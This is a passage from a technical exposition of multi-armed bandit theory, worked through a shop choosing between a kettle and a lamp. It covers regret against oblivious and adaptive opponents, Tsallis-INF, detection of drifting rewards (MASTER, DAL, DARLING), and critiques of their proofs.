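- some *adaptive* opponent causes an *expected* regret of at least T^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(T log T).

Since α can be close to 1 and ε close to 0, an algorithm this fast cannot guarantee regret near √T with high probability against oblivious opponents, or in expectation against adaptive ones. The theorem does not rule out expected regret near √T against oblivious opponents or pseudo-regret near √T against adaptive ones, and Auer and Chiang's algorithm, SAPO, achieves both. For a fixed number of actions, its pseudo-regret is of order log T under stationary rewards and √(T log T) against adversaries.

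The proof relies on how rarely a shop with such low regret can show the lamp. The kettle earns exactly half a sale from every customer, while the lamp sells with probability 3/8. The rounds are divided into phases, each three times as long as the one before. There are about log T phases, and the shop can show the lamp only about (log T)^β times in all, so in some phase the expected number of times it shows the lamp is only about (log T)^(β−1). The oblivious opponent raises the lamp's chance of selling to 5/8 from the start of that phase.

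With so few trials, the lamp may by chance keep looking like the worse product for the whole phase. This happens with probability at least of order T^(−ε), because β − 1 is less than 1. The shop then loses an eighth of a sale per customer compared with offering the lamp. The kettle's earlier lead makes up at most half of this loss, because the previous phases together are less than half as long as this one.

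In the other runs, the shop may notice the change, switch from the kettle to the lamp, and do better than it would by always recommending either one. Its regret is then negative, which can offset the rare disasters in the expected regret. The adaptive opponent prevents this by counting the lamp recommendations in the critical phase and lowering the lamp's chance back to 3/8 once the count passes a threshold. The shop then gains almost nothing by noticing the change, so the disasters dominate the expected regret.

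Pseudo-regret can stay small even here, because it compares the shop with one product across all runs. In most runs the lamp falls back to 3/8, so the kettle is better on average, and the shop has roughly kept up with the kettle. Expected regret is stricter because its benchmark can be the lamp in the disastrous runs and the kettle in the rest.

The theorem is about very long runs. With α − ε = 0.9, for example, the second lower bound is positive only for runs of more than roughly a hundred million rounds.

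### Tsallis-INF: one formula for both cases

If pseudo-regret is the measure, the shop needs neither tests nor a switch. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, kept Exp3's importance-weighted estimates and changed only the formula that turns them into probabilities. In round t, their algorithm gives product a the probability

pₜ(a) = 4 / (ηₜ(L(a) − x))², with ηₜ = 2/√t,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from a trade-off between a low estimated loss and a term, the Tsallis entropy, that favours spreading the probabilities out. INF stands for "implicitly normalized forecaster", after the implicit definition of x.

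A rough calculation shows why this suits stationary rewards. After t customers, the lamp's estimated loss exceeds the kettle's by about Δt, so the formula gives the lamp a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). If Δ is 0.2, that is one recommendation in 400 after 10,000 customers and one in 40,000 after a million. Over T rounds, the algorithm recommends the lamp about ln T / Δ² times and loses about ln T / Δ sales as a result. This loss has the same form as UCB1's bound. Zimmert and Seldin explain that showing the lamp more often would lose too many sales, while showing it less often would leave too great a risk of misjudging which product is best.

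Their theorem bounds pseudo-regret by 4√(KT) + 1 against every opponent, including adaptive ones. If the rewards are stationary and one action is best, it also gives the bound

Σ (4 ln T + 12)/Δₐ + 4 ln T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 8,

where the sum runs over the other actions and Δ_min is the smallest gap. For the shop with a million customers, the two bounds are 5,658 and 406 sales. The algorithm does not need to know T or the gaps. Exp3's bound of 1,665 is smaller than 5,658 because its constant is better, but it contains the factor √(ln K), which grows with the number of actions.

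Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, derive both kinds of bound from one inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, and a slightly different learning rate, they show that the regret R satisfies

R ≤ Σ (16/√t) E[√pₜ(a)],

where the sum runs over all rounds and all actions except the best one. On any schedule, the values √pₜ(a) in a round add up to at most √(K − 1), so R is at most 32√((K − 1)T).

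Under stationary rewards, the pseudo-regret is also *equal* to the sum of Δₐ E[pₜ(a)], since every recommendation of a costs Δₐ on average. Now write R as 2R − R, use the inequality for 2R and the equality for the R that is subtracted. The result is

R ≤ Σ E[32√pₜ(a)/√t − Δₐpₜ(a)].

The bracket is at most 256/(Δₐt) for every value of pₜ(a). Summing over the rounds gives at most 256(1 + ln T)/Δₐ for each inferior action. Lee and Orabona did not try to keep the constants small. This technique is called *self-bounding* because it bounds the regret in terms of the regret itself.

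The second half of this proof uses stationarity only for the equality, which holds whenever the *gaps* stay fixed, even if the levels change. Suppose both products sell better before Christmas, or worse after some pattern of recommendations, but the kettle's chance of selling always exceeds the lamp's by 0.2. Zimmert and Seldin show that the pseudo-regret is still logarithmic, although these rewards can be adaptive. The argument also still works if an opponent tampers with the rewards of at most 100 customers, but the shop's guarantee rises from 406 to 606 sales.

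UCB1 can fail when reward levels move, even if the gaps between actions stay fixed. Zimmert and Seldin constructed environments of this kind in which UCB1 had almost linear regret and Tsallis-INF had logarithmic regret. Thompson sampling, the method from the 1933 work on clinical trials, also had almost linear regret in one of them. It draws a plausible success rate for each action from the data so far and chooses the action with the highest draw, so random choices alone don't protect against moving levels. Under ordinary stationary rewards with average losses near 1/2, Thompson sampling was slightly better than Tsallis-INF, which clearly outperformed the other methods in the comparison.

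### Extending both guarantees to other problems

Tsallis-INF is designed for a list of separate actions. Richer problems, such as those with contexts or with rewards that are a linear function of an action's features, each needed a new formula and careful tuning. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) presents a general construction that adds two layers to an algorithm with only a worst-case guarantee.

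The outer layer keeps a candidate for the best action, initially a random one. It makes another action the candidate and restarts when that action has received at least half of the recommendations since the last restart and this period is at least twice as long as the previous one. Within each period, regret has to be logarithmic only if the candidate is the best action. Otherwise a √T guarantee is enough, because under stationary rewards the best action soon receives most of the recommendations and becomes the candidate.

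The inner layer is a bandit problem with two options in each round: play the candidate, or let the original algorithm choose among the other actions. The original algorithm therefore receives feedback in only some rounds. The construction works if the original algorithm's regret grows only moderately as feedback becomes rarer, which Dann and colleagues verify for several standard methods.

For linear rewards, this produced the first algorithm with regret of order log T in the stationary case and √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the adversarial case. For problems with contexts and M policies, the bounds are of order K log M log T / Δ in the stationary case and √(KT log M) in the adversarial case, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and any other. If many policies perform almost equally well, Δ can be so small that the stationary bound is no better than the adversarial one.

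More recent papers study practical complications. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives near-optimal regret bounds for both stationary and adversarial rewards when the rewards arrive late, for example because customers take a week to decide. In *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026), several learners share information only with their neighbours. The regret of the paper's method is optimal up to logarithmic factors in the adversarial case and logarithmic in the stationary case.

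Other work replaces T in the adversarial bound with a measure of how hard the actual rewards were. *Data-dependent Bounds with T-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees ...* (2025) considers several such measures, including L*, the total loss of the best action. If the kettle would sell to 99% of a million customers, L* is 10,000. Ignoring constants, √(KL*) is 141 sales for two products, while √(KT) is 1,414.

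*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret ...* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm with pseudo-regret of order √(KL*) + K against adversaries and the logarithmic bound for stationary rewards with one best action. Earlier algorithms had an extra logarithmic factor in the first bound or needed to know L* in advance. The obstacle in Tsallis-INF's analysis is an action with a very small probability p. If only that action has a loss, the shop's expected loss is p, but the noise term is of order √p, which is far larger. Zhang's algorithm therefore adjusts the probabilities before drawing an action, reducing the smallest to zero, and, like Exp3-IX, adds an offset to the denominator of each loss estimate. Its learning rate depends on the losses observed so far, so it needs neither T nor L*.

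These advances are consistent with Auer and Chiang's theorem because Zhang bounds pseudo-regret, as do Dann and colleagues. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) studies problems in which the learner chooses a combination of actions, and it also compares the learner with the fixed choice that is best in expectation. It states that bounding this pseudo-regret does not bound the expected regret against the best choice in hindsight.

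### Naming the best action at the end

Suppose instead that the shop can experiment freely for a year and must then name the product that would have sold best over the whole year. Its sales during the year don't count, only the probability that it names the wrong product. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best of both worlds* that no learner can be optimal at this task for both stationary and adversarial rewards. The result dates from 2018, and the 2026 version adds computer-checked proofs.

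For stationary rewards, a good learner stops testing weak products early. Suppose there are 100 products, of which the best sells with probability 0.8, the second with 0.7 and the rest with 0.3. The difficulty of a stationary problem depends on the largest value of k/Δ², where k is a product's rank and Δ is the gap between its probability of selling and the best product's. The second product gives 2/0.1² = 200 and the hundredth gives 100/0.5² = 400, so the difficulty is 400. For a learner that tests all K products equally often, the difficulty is K/Δ_min², where Δ_min is the smallest gap. This is 100/0.1² = 10,000, so that learner needs roughly 25 times as many customers for the same reliability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

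Against an oblivious opponent, however, testing products uniformly at random is optimal, up to constants in the exponent of the error probability. The opponent can exploit any product that the learner rarely tests. During the first half of the year, this product looks weak, and its true sales rate has one of two slightly different values. In the second half, it receives a fixed reward in every round, just large enough to bring its total close to the leader's, while all the others receive nothing. The small difference in the first half then determines which product has the highest total for the year, but the learner has too few observations from that period to detect it.

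To protect a learner from such schedules, it must keep testing products that look hopeless, and on some stationary problems this makes the optimal error rate unattainable. The conflict is sharper than for regret because identification demands a much smaller chance of error. For logarithmic regret, the chance of misjudging the best action may fall as slowly as 1/T, and a number of trials proportional to log T is enough for that. The optimal error probability in identification falls exponentially with the number of rounds, which requires far more trials of each serious contender. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also determine, up to logarithmic factors, how much worse a robust learner must do on each stationary problem. They present an algorithm without tuning parameters that achieves this rate and matches uniform testing when rewards are adversarial.

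## Drifting rewards and a benchmark that moves

With few actions, Exp3 keeps regret against the best fixed action small on every schedule, but that guarantee can be nearly worthless when the best action changes. Suppose the kettle sells with probability 0.9 to each of the first 500,000 customers and 0.1 to each of the next 500,000, while the lamp's probabilities are reversed. Showing either product to everybody makes 500,000 sales on average. A shop that ignores its sales records and tosses a coin for each customer also averages 500,000, so its pseudo-regret is zero. Exp3's regret bound of 1,665 sales guarantees an average of about 498,000, slightly fewer than the coin toss. Showing the kettle in the first half and the lamp in the second would average 900,000.

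*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) calls the best fixed action a static oracle and the best action in each round a dynamic oracle. The gap between their total rewards can grow linearly with the number of rounds T, so low regret against the static oracle does not guarantee low regret against the dynamic one.

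### Dynamic regret needs a limit on change

Write μₜ(a) for the mean reward of action a in round t. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner with the action that has the highest mean in each round:

D(T) = Σ maxₐ μₜ(a) − E[Σ μₜ(aₜ)].

The shop that tosses coins has a dynamic regret of 400,000.

No learner can keep dynamic regret sublinear on every schedule. In the earlier example, each customer wants one of the two products, chosen by a fair coin, so no learner can expect more than T/2 sales. If all the coins are tossed before the first customer arrives, they fix a table of rewards in which every mean is 0 or 1, and the benchmark makes T sales. The learner's dynamic regret averaged over all possible tables is T/2, so it must be at least T/2 on some table. Each product's reward in that table depends only on the round number, so the rewards are memoryless. With K products, one of which sells in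 each round, the bound becomes (1 − 1/K)T. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) treats sublinear dynamic regret as generally unattainable without constraints on the environment.

### Switches and variation

There are two usual constraints. One limits L, the number of stretches within which all the means stay constant, so that L − 1 is the number of changes. The other is the *variation budget* of Besbes and colleagues, which limits the total movement of the means:

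Σ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V.

The budget allows any number of changes, sudden or gradual, as long as they total no more than V. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) gives the optimal rates as √(LT) for switches and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T for variation, leaving out logarithms and the number of actions. The table applies these rates to a million customers. In the slow crossing, the kettle's probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the whole period while the lamp's rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

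| Schedule | L | V | Switching rate | Variation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap halfway | 2 | 0.8 | 1,414 | 10,283 |
| Slow crossing | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 1,000,000 | 10,283 |

Counting switches is much better for a rare, abrupt change and useless for a slow drift.

The exponent 2/3 comes from a lower bound that Besbes and colleagues prove by dividing the rounds into batches of length B and setting a new stationary problem of the hardest kind in each. One randomly chosen product sells more often than the others by a margin ε of about 1/√B, too small to detect reliably within the batch. Nothing learned in one batch helps in the next, so the learner loses about εB = √B per batch, or T/√B in total. The rewards vary by about εT/B = T/B^(3/2) over all the batches, so a variation budget of V allows batches as short as (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss is then V^(1/3)T^(2/3). With a million customers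 and V = 1, this gives 100 batches of 10,000 customers, a difference of 0.01 between the products, and a loss of the order of 10,000 sales.

If the total variation V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. Besbes and colleagues note that this explains an earlier finding that regret is linear when the means follow Brownian motion. If V is below about 1/√T, regret still grows as √T, as it does in the worst case for stationary rewards.

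### Forgetting on a schedule

A learner facing drift has to decide how much past data to use. Older data reduce the noise in its estimates but may describe products that no longer sell as they did.

The simplest method is to restart at fixed intervals. Suppose the shop runs Exp3 on the slow crossing and erases its estimates after every 10,000 customers. Within each block, Exp3's bound limits the loss against the block's best fixed product to 167 sales, or about 16,650 over 100 blocks. The best product may change within a block, but a product that leads at some point in the block is never worse than the current leader by more than twice the block's variation. Over all blocks, this adds at most 2 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 16,000 lost sales. The dynamic oracle sells 700,000 on this schedule, so the shop sells at least 667,000 on average, compared with 500,000 for either product alone.

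A *sliding window* discards old rewards more gradually. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) describes a version of UCB1 that computes its averages and bonuses from recent rounds only. *Discounting* keeps all the data but gives older rewards less weight. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that UCB-type methods with periodic resets, a sliding window or discounting all reach the optimal order under a variation budget.

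The right interval, window or discount depends on V, which the shop rarely knows. When changes are rare, a fixed interval also makes the shop relearn the same facts, dozens of times on the schedule with one swap. Wei and Luo report that outside the simpler bandit problems, such as when rewards are linear in an action's features, forgetting at a fixed rate gives regret of L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even if L is known. For L = 2 and a million rounds, that is 12,600, compared with 1,414 at the optimal regret rate.

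### Testing for a change

The alternative is to restart only when the data show a change. A common tool is the generalised likelihood ratio test. It takes the rewards of one product in order and tries every point at which they could be split in two. For each split it measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than one overall average does:

k · kl(p₁, p) + (n − k) · kl(p₂, p),

where p₁ is the average of the first k rewards, p₂ the average of the other n − k, p the average of all n, and kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). A large value at any split triggers a restart.

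Suppose the lamp sold 5 times in 50 trials and then 9 times in the next 10. The statistic at that split is 13.09. A threshold used in practice is ln(n^(3/2)√T), which is 13.05 for n = 60 trials and T = 1,000,000 customers, so ten trials after the change are just enough to detect it.

But the shop has to make those ten trials, and a good stationary algorithm shows the weaker product less and less often. If the lamp improves while the shop is showing the kettle, the shop can't detect the change from the kettle's sales. Many detection methods therefore add *forced exploration*, which means trying actions on a schedule, regardless of which action the learner would otherwise choose.

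### MASTER: converting a stationary algorithm

Wei and Luo proposed a single procedure, called MASTER, that converts any good stationary algorithm into one with low dynamic regret. It uses the original algorithm as a black box and does not require knowing L or V.

A low regret bound is not enough to qualify. At the start of each round, the original algorithm must output an estimate fₜ of the best mean reward available. Let ρ(t) be its average regret bound after t rounds, typically of order 1/√t, and let Vₜ be the variation since it started. Whenever Vₜ ≤ ρ(t), two conditions must hold with high probability:

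- fₜ is at least the lowest value that the best mean has taken so far, minus Vₜ;
- the average of the estimates exceeds the average reward by at most ρ(t) + Vₜ.

If the rewards are stationary, the estimate is therefore never too low, and the learner earns nearly as much as it estimates. UCB1 meets both conditions when its highest index is used as the estimate. Wei and Luo know of no UCB-type algorithm that violates them. The bound in terms of L requires the conditions to hold only under stationary rewards.

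MASTER works in blocks whose lengths double.

1. At the start of a block of length 2ⁿ, it divides the block into slots of length 2ᵐ, for every m from 0 to n. In each slot it schedules a fresh copy of the algorithm with probability ρ(2ⁿ)/ρ(2ᵐ). In a block of about a million rounds, there are 1,024 slots of length 1,024, and each receives a copy with probability 1/32.
2. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses the action and learns from the reward. Longer copies pause.
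3. Test 1 checks whether a copy that has just finished earned much more than the lowest estimate in the block so far. If so, some action has improved without the older copies noticing.
4. Test 2 checks whether average earnings since the start of the block have fallen far below the estimates. If either test fires, MASTER discards everything and begins again with a block of length 1.

Short copies detect large changes quickly, and long copies detect small ones. Wei and Luo's theorem bounds dynamic regret by the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, up to logarithmic factors. They apply it to bandits with and without contexts, linear rewards, and several kinds of reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the situations the learner meets next.

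### Tests that cannot fire

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate how large a difference each test requires. Test 1 requires at least 54(log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) ρ(2ᵐ), where δ is a small error probability, and Test 2 has 18 in place of 54. For a million rounds, even with δ near 1 and the smallest permitted ρ, Test 1 requires a difference of 15.6 sales per customer and Test 2 requires 5.2. No difference can exceed 1, so neither test is ever triggered.

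Gerogiannis and colleagues put the shortest workable run at 1.24 billion rounds, and at 143 billion for two actions with the ρ that Wei and Luo propose for such bandits. The 1.24 billion figure comes from Test 1. By the same arithmetic, Test 2 could fire from about 80 million rounds. The regret bound has the optimal order, but its factors are so large that it exceeds T, and is therefore uninformative, up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. For a million customers, it allows a loss of 1.4 billion sales.

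The experiments used five actions, 100,000 rounds and 4,000 runs per setting. In one problem, each change moved the means of randomly chosen actions by 0.1 to 0.4. In a harder one, the worst action became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. MASTER declared no changes in any setting, and its regret was similar to that of an algorithm that restarts at random in 5% of rounds. GLRklUCB, which combines forced exploration with the likelihood ratio test, declared 8.3 changes on average when the first problem had ten, but only 1.2 when the harder problem had ten. Detectors without forced exploration often had even lower regret, so over 100,000 rounds the forced trials may add more regret than they prevent.

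None of this contradicts Wei and Luo's theorem, which concerns growth as T increases. However, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) objects to a lemma in the proof that calculates how soon a copy of a given length will start. The lemma treats each slot as a fresh random draw, given that the block is still running. But a block ends when a test fires, and whether a test fires depends on which copies MASTER scheduled. Knowing that the block is still running therefore gives information about the draws, so the stated probability is wrong. The paper's main text says the error can't be fixed, as far as its authors know, while the appendix only doubts that there is an easy fix. If this assessment is right, the theorem is unproved but not refuted.

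For finitely many actions, the rates do not depend on MASTER. According to Wei and Luo, specialised algorithms from 2019 reach them, with and without contexts, when L and V are unknown. The automatic conversion is now in doubt. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) adapts MASTER's scheduling to a learner that can see only some of its rewards, and its proof is worth checking for the same step.

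### DAL and DARLING

The critics propose Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) as a replacement. The first version, *DAL* (2025), checks for changes in the rewards, whereas MASTER checks for violations of a regret guarantee. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to nine kinds of bandit problem. DAL alternates between trying each action in a small test set once and running a stationary algorithm for a long stretch. When a detector finds a change in any monitored average, DAL restarts both the algorithm and the detector.

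If the stationary algorithm has regret of order √T and the test set is small enough, DAL has dynamic regret of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that every change is detectable and that successive changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect its samples.

This second assumption is demanding. With two products and a million customers, the theorem's schedule forces a trial of each product only once in about 540,000 customers. If the detector needed two samples of each product before the first change, the assumption would rule out any change within the first million customers. DAL's guarantee therefore covers only runs much longer than those in the experiments, a weakness similar to MASTER's.

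DAL detects changes anyway in the finite-action experiments because its detector also uses the stationary algorithm's own observations, a variant the theorem does not analyse. Each simulation ran for 50,000 rounds, and results were averaged over 15 runs. Rewards either changed abruptly about 9, 76 or 660 times or drifted steadily, and the simulations did not enforce the required spacing. DAL had lower dynamic regret than its competitors, including some that knew the amount of change in advance, and its lead was largest when changes were rare. On nine real datasets, including click logs, stock prices and clinical-trial records, it was best or close to best.

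Another experiment compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting method given the true amount of variation, when the means drifted by a random walk. For the smallest drifts, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's in one model with yes-or-no rewards and 7.3 times in a related model. For large drifts, WeightUCB had lower regret in two of the three models. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that a slow drift looks stationary for long enough to learn from, while a fast one makes the estimates inaccurate before the detector can respond.

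Low regret does not require detecting every change. In a test where the detector used data only from forced trials, DAL detected an average of 5.1 of 9.3 changes. Choosing the trials based on the evidence so far raised the number detected to 6.3 and cut the average delay from 1,624 to 1,030 rounds, but regret barely changed (from 3,055 to 3,083). Over a million rounds, the same modification lowered regret by 13%.

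DARLING applies this design to reinforcement learning. In scheduled test episodes, it acts at random and checks both the rewards and the transitions between situations for changes. Its proven guarantee for finitely many situations matches a lower bound from the same paper, but it requires well-separated changes and random actions that reach every situation often enough. DARLING collected more reward than every competitor, including MASTER, over 50,000 episodes on ten simulated benchmarks with up to 659 changes on average, although almost all of the tests violated those requirements. The evidence for detection is thus mostly experimental and comes largely from the group that designed the methods.

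### What should count as change?

Dynamic regret and V both depend on the mean rewards, which the learner never observes, so both can change even when the sales stay the same. In Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's example of the lamp, a coin toss decides whether it would sell to each customer. The shop can show either the lamp or a kettle that sells with probability 0.8. If the lamp's mean is taken to be 0 or 1 according to the coin, the dynamic oracle sells to 90% of a million customers. A shop can do no better than always showing the kettle and selling to 80%, so its dynamic regret is 100,000, and V is about 500,000. If the lamp's mean is taken to be 0.5 throughout, the same shop with the same sales has zero dynamic regret, and V is also zero.

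Liu, Kuang and Van Roy conclude that dynamic regret can be a poor measure of how well a learner performs. They also argue that defining nonstationarity as a changing reward distribution has led to algorithms that explore too much. A shop that mistook the lamp's jumps for real change would keep discarding its data and testing the lamp again, losing an average of 0.3 sales per test. Under their definition, this bandit is stationary.

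A variation-budget bound holds under every description of the rewards that fits its assumptions, so the shop may choose the description with the least variation. This works for the lamp, whose rewards are independent across rounds under either description, but not for the news site where fresh articles keep replacing old ones. Using the average click rate of all articles would make the mean constant, but successive clicks on the same article would still be dependent, which violates the theorems' assumptions. With each article's own click rate, the variation grows in proportion to T, so the best possible guarantee is linear and cannot be used to tell a good learner from a bad one. Min and Russo instead bound the long-run regret per round in terms of the entropy rate of the sequence of best actions, which measures how unpredictable each new best action is given the earlier ones. On a site whose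 best slot seldom changes, that bound can be small even though the total variation keeps growing.

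## When a guarantee survives an opponent who watches

Drifting rewards change regardless of what the shop does, but a competitor who studies the shop's front page can also change them in response. Proofs are easier when the opponent must fix every reward in advance, so many regret bounds are first proved against oblivious opponents. Some of these bounds carry over to adaptive opponents with almost no loss, while others fail completely. Regret against an adaptive opponent is still measured on the rewards that actually occurred.

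### Pseudo-regret, expected regret and high-probability regret

A randomised learner's regret varies from run to run, and a theorem can bound it in three ways.

- *Pseudo-regret* is max over a of E[Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)]. It compares the learner with the one action that is best on average over all runs.
- *Expected regret* is E[max over a of Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)]. It picks the best action separately in each run and then averages.
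- A *high-probability* bound puts a ceiling on the regret in all but a fraction δ of runs, say 1%.

Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, because picking the best action separately in each run can only raise the benchmark. The two are equal if the opponent fixes the whole table of rewards in advance, because each action's total is then the same in every run, so the same action is always best.

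Against an adaptive opponent, the table depends on the learner's draws. Suppose the shop tosses a fair coin for each customer. The first customer buys nothing, but a competitor notes which product she was shown and arranges for the other product to sell to all of the next million customers, and the one she saw to none. Before the first toss, each product is equally likely to be the one that sells, so each would sell 500,000 on average if always shown. The shop also averages 500,000, so its pseudo-regret is zero. In every run, however, one product would have sold a million times. The expected regret is therefore 500,000, and the regret exceeds 498,000 in practically every run.

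Even on a fixed table, expected regret can be small when some runs have large regret. A shop with a regret of 100,000 in one run out of a hundred and zero in the others has an expected regret of only 1,000. But if regret is at most B with probability 1 − δ, expected regret is at most B + δT, because no run can have a regret above T.

### The classical reduction

Lemma 4.1 of *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a general condition, with three premises, under which a guarantee against oblivious opponents extends to adaptive ones.

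1. The learner draws each action with fresh randomness, independent of all its earlier draws.
2. The odds it uses in round t depend only on the opponent's past moves. In the shop, these are the full lists of rewards for earlier customers. The odds may not depend on which products the shop happened to draw.
3. On every schedule written in advance, expected regret is at most B.

As always in this setting, the opponent chooses the round's rewards without seeing the current draw.

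To see why this is enough, we credit the shop for its odds instead of its draws. If it shows the kettle with probability 0.7 to a customer who would buy only the kettle, it gets 0.7 of a sale. A finished run against a watching competitor leaves a table of rewards. If that table had been written before the first customer arrived, then by premise 2 the shop would have used the same odds in every round and received the same credit. By premise 3, that credit is within B of the best product's total. This is true of every table, so it doesn't matter how the competitor chose this one.

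The shop's actual sales differ from its credit only through the luck of the draws. By premise 1, this luck averages zero in each round, whatever happened before. Expected regret against the adaptive opponent is therefore still at most B. A standard inequality for sums of this kind, due to Hoeffding and Azuma, gives the high-probability version: with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ B + √((T/2) ln(1/δ)).

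Under full information, the exponential weighting used in Exp3 doesn't need to estimate rewards, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give it a regret bound of B = √((T ln K)/2). For two products and a million customers, B is 589 sales. A bound that holds in at least 99% of runs is 1,517 sales higher, or 2,106 in total, and it applies against any competitor, however closely it watches.

*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) adapts the lemma to losses that need not be convex in the action. When losses are convex, the learner can often do without randomness, and the difference between oblivious and adaptive opponents then disappears.

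A guarantee against adaptive opponents can be useful even when the opponent is oblivious. Pedramfar and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing Meta-algorithms in Online Convex Optimization*, study learners that choose a point in a convex set and observe the slope of the loss there. They prove that an algorithm designed for fully adaptive opponents and exact slopes has a similar regret bound against oblivious opponents when the slopes are noisy. The noise may depend on the point the learner chose, so the algorithm receives the same kind of feedback as it would from an opponent who reacts to its choices.

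### One draw for the whole game

A learner that ignores premise 1 can lose everything. Follow the perturbed leader, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Hannan, adds a random head start to each action's total and then picks the action with the highest total. Hutter and Poland (2005) analyse this method under full information in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*. With two products and a million customers, their head starts average about 1,201 sales each, and the expected regret is at most 1,665 on every schedule fixed in advance.

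On a fixed schedule, the shop's expected sales are the same whether it draws the head starts once, before the first customer, or draws new ones for every customer. The chance of showing the kettle to customer 500 depends only on the totals so far and the distribution of the head starts, and the expected total is the sum of the expected sales to each customer.

The two versions perform very differently against a competitor who watches. Suppose the shop draws once, and the kettle's head start exceeds the lamp's by 700.5 sales. The competitor doesn't know this number, but it sees the shop show the kettle in the first round, when nobody buys anything. It then makes every customer want only the lamp. When the lamp's total is 701 ahead, the shop switches to the lamp and makes a sale. The competitor now knows that the difference between the head starts is between 700 and 701. From then on, it predicts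 which product the shop will show next and makes the customer want the other one. After a million customers, the shop has made one sale, while showing either product every time would have made about 500,000.

When the shop draws new head starts for every customer, its past choices don't help predict the next draw. The shop's odds of making each choice depend only on the totals, which the competitor already knows. The first two premises therefore hold, and the guarantee survives. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) set out the argument as a chain in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*.

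1. Prove a bound on expected regret for fixed noise against an oblivious opponent. This is the easiest case, since the same noise appears in every round and most of its effect cancels.
2. Replace the fixed noise with fresh noise. Expected regret against an oblivious opponent stays the same.
3. Apply the classical reduction to get a high-probability bound against an adaptive opponent.

The last step adds √(2T ln(1/δ)), twice the term in the lemma, because payoffs in this problem run from −1 to 1. The method needs an adaptive guarantee because it finds a stable joint strategy for many players by setting two learners against each other, and each learner reacts to the other's past choices. It runs an algorithm that redraws its noise, and the fixed-noise version appears only in the proof.

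*Relax and Localize* (2012) points out that earlier methods of this type assumed an oblivious opponent, which let them reuse a single perturbation. Its own algorithms draw a new perturbation in each round, and its proofs deal with adaptive opponents directly.

Fresh draws help even on a fixed schedule, because one unlucky draw no longer affects the whole run. Suppose the shop expects to miss 500,000 sales. With fresh noise, Hutter and Poland's bound puts the actual number within 2,739 of that in at least 98.6% of runs. For a single draw, they offer only Markov's inequality, which allows the number to reach twice its average in up to half of all runs.

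*Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) uses a more general fix. Its learner runs independent copies of an algorithm on the same examples and uses a different copy to answer each round. Anyone who knew the examples could simulate that copy without knowing the earlier answers, which is what premise 2 requires. For the perturbed leader, this amounts to redrawing the noise each round. Hanneke and Wang face the same difficulty with infinite action sets. There, a method that samples a short list of actions only once loses its guarantee against an adaptive opponent, so they replace it.

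### Why bandit feedback needs more care

Under bandit feedback, premise 2 fails even if every draw is fresh. Suppose the first customer would buy the kettle but not the lamp. The shop records a sale if it shows her the kettle and a failure if it shows her the lamp. Its odds of showing each item to the second customer therefore depend on which one it showed the first, although the table of rewards is the same. For this reason, Hutter and Poland restrict their equivalence between oblivious and adaptive opponents to full information.

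The replay argument now bounds only the average regret. On one fixed table, the shop's odds can follow many paths, some luckier than others, and premise 3 bounds the average over all of them. An opponent who wrote the table in advance is limited to this average, but one who watches can see which path the shop is on and change the rewards accordingly.

Importance-weighted estimates depend heavily on luck. Suppose Exp3 shows the lamp with probability 0.001 during a period in which no customer would buy it. After 1,000 customers, the lamp's true loss for the period is 1,000. There is a 37% chance that the shop has never shown the lamp in this period, in which case the estimate has not changed. Otherwise, each showing has added about 1,000 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but its error is often as large as the true loss.

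Exp3's bound of 1,665 on pseudo-regret still holds when the rewards respond to the history so far. Each new estimate is correct on average given that history, which is enough for pseudo-regret because its benchmark is fixed before the draws. The benchmark for expected regret is chosen afterwards, so the proof needs an estimate that is reliable in the same run for whichever product ends up best.

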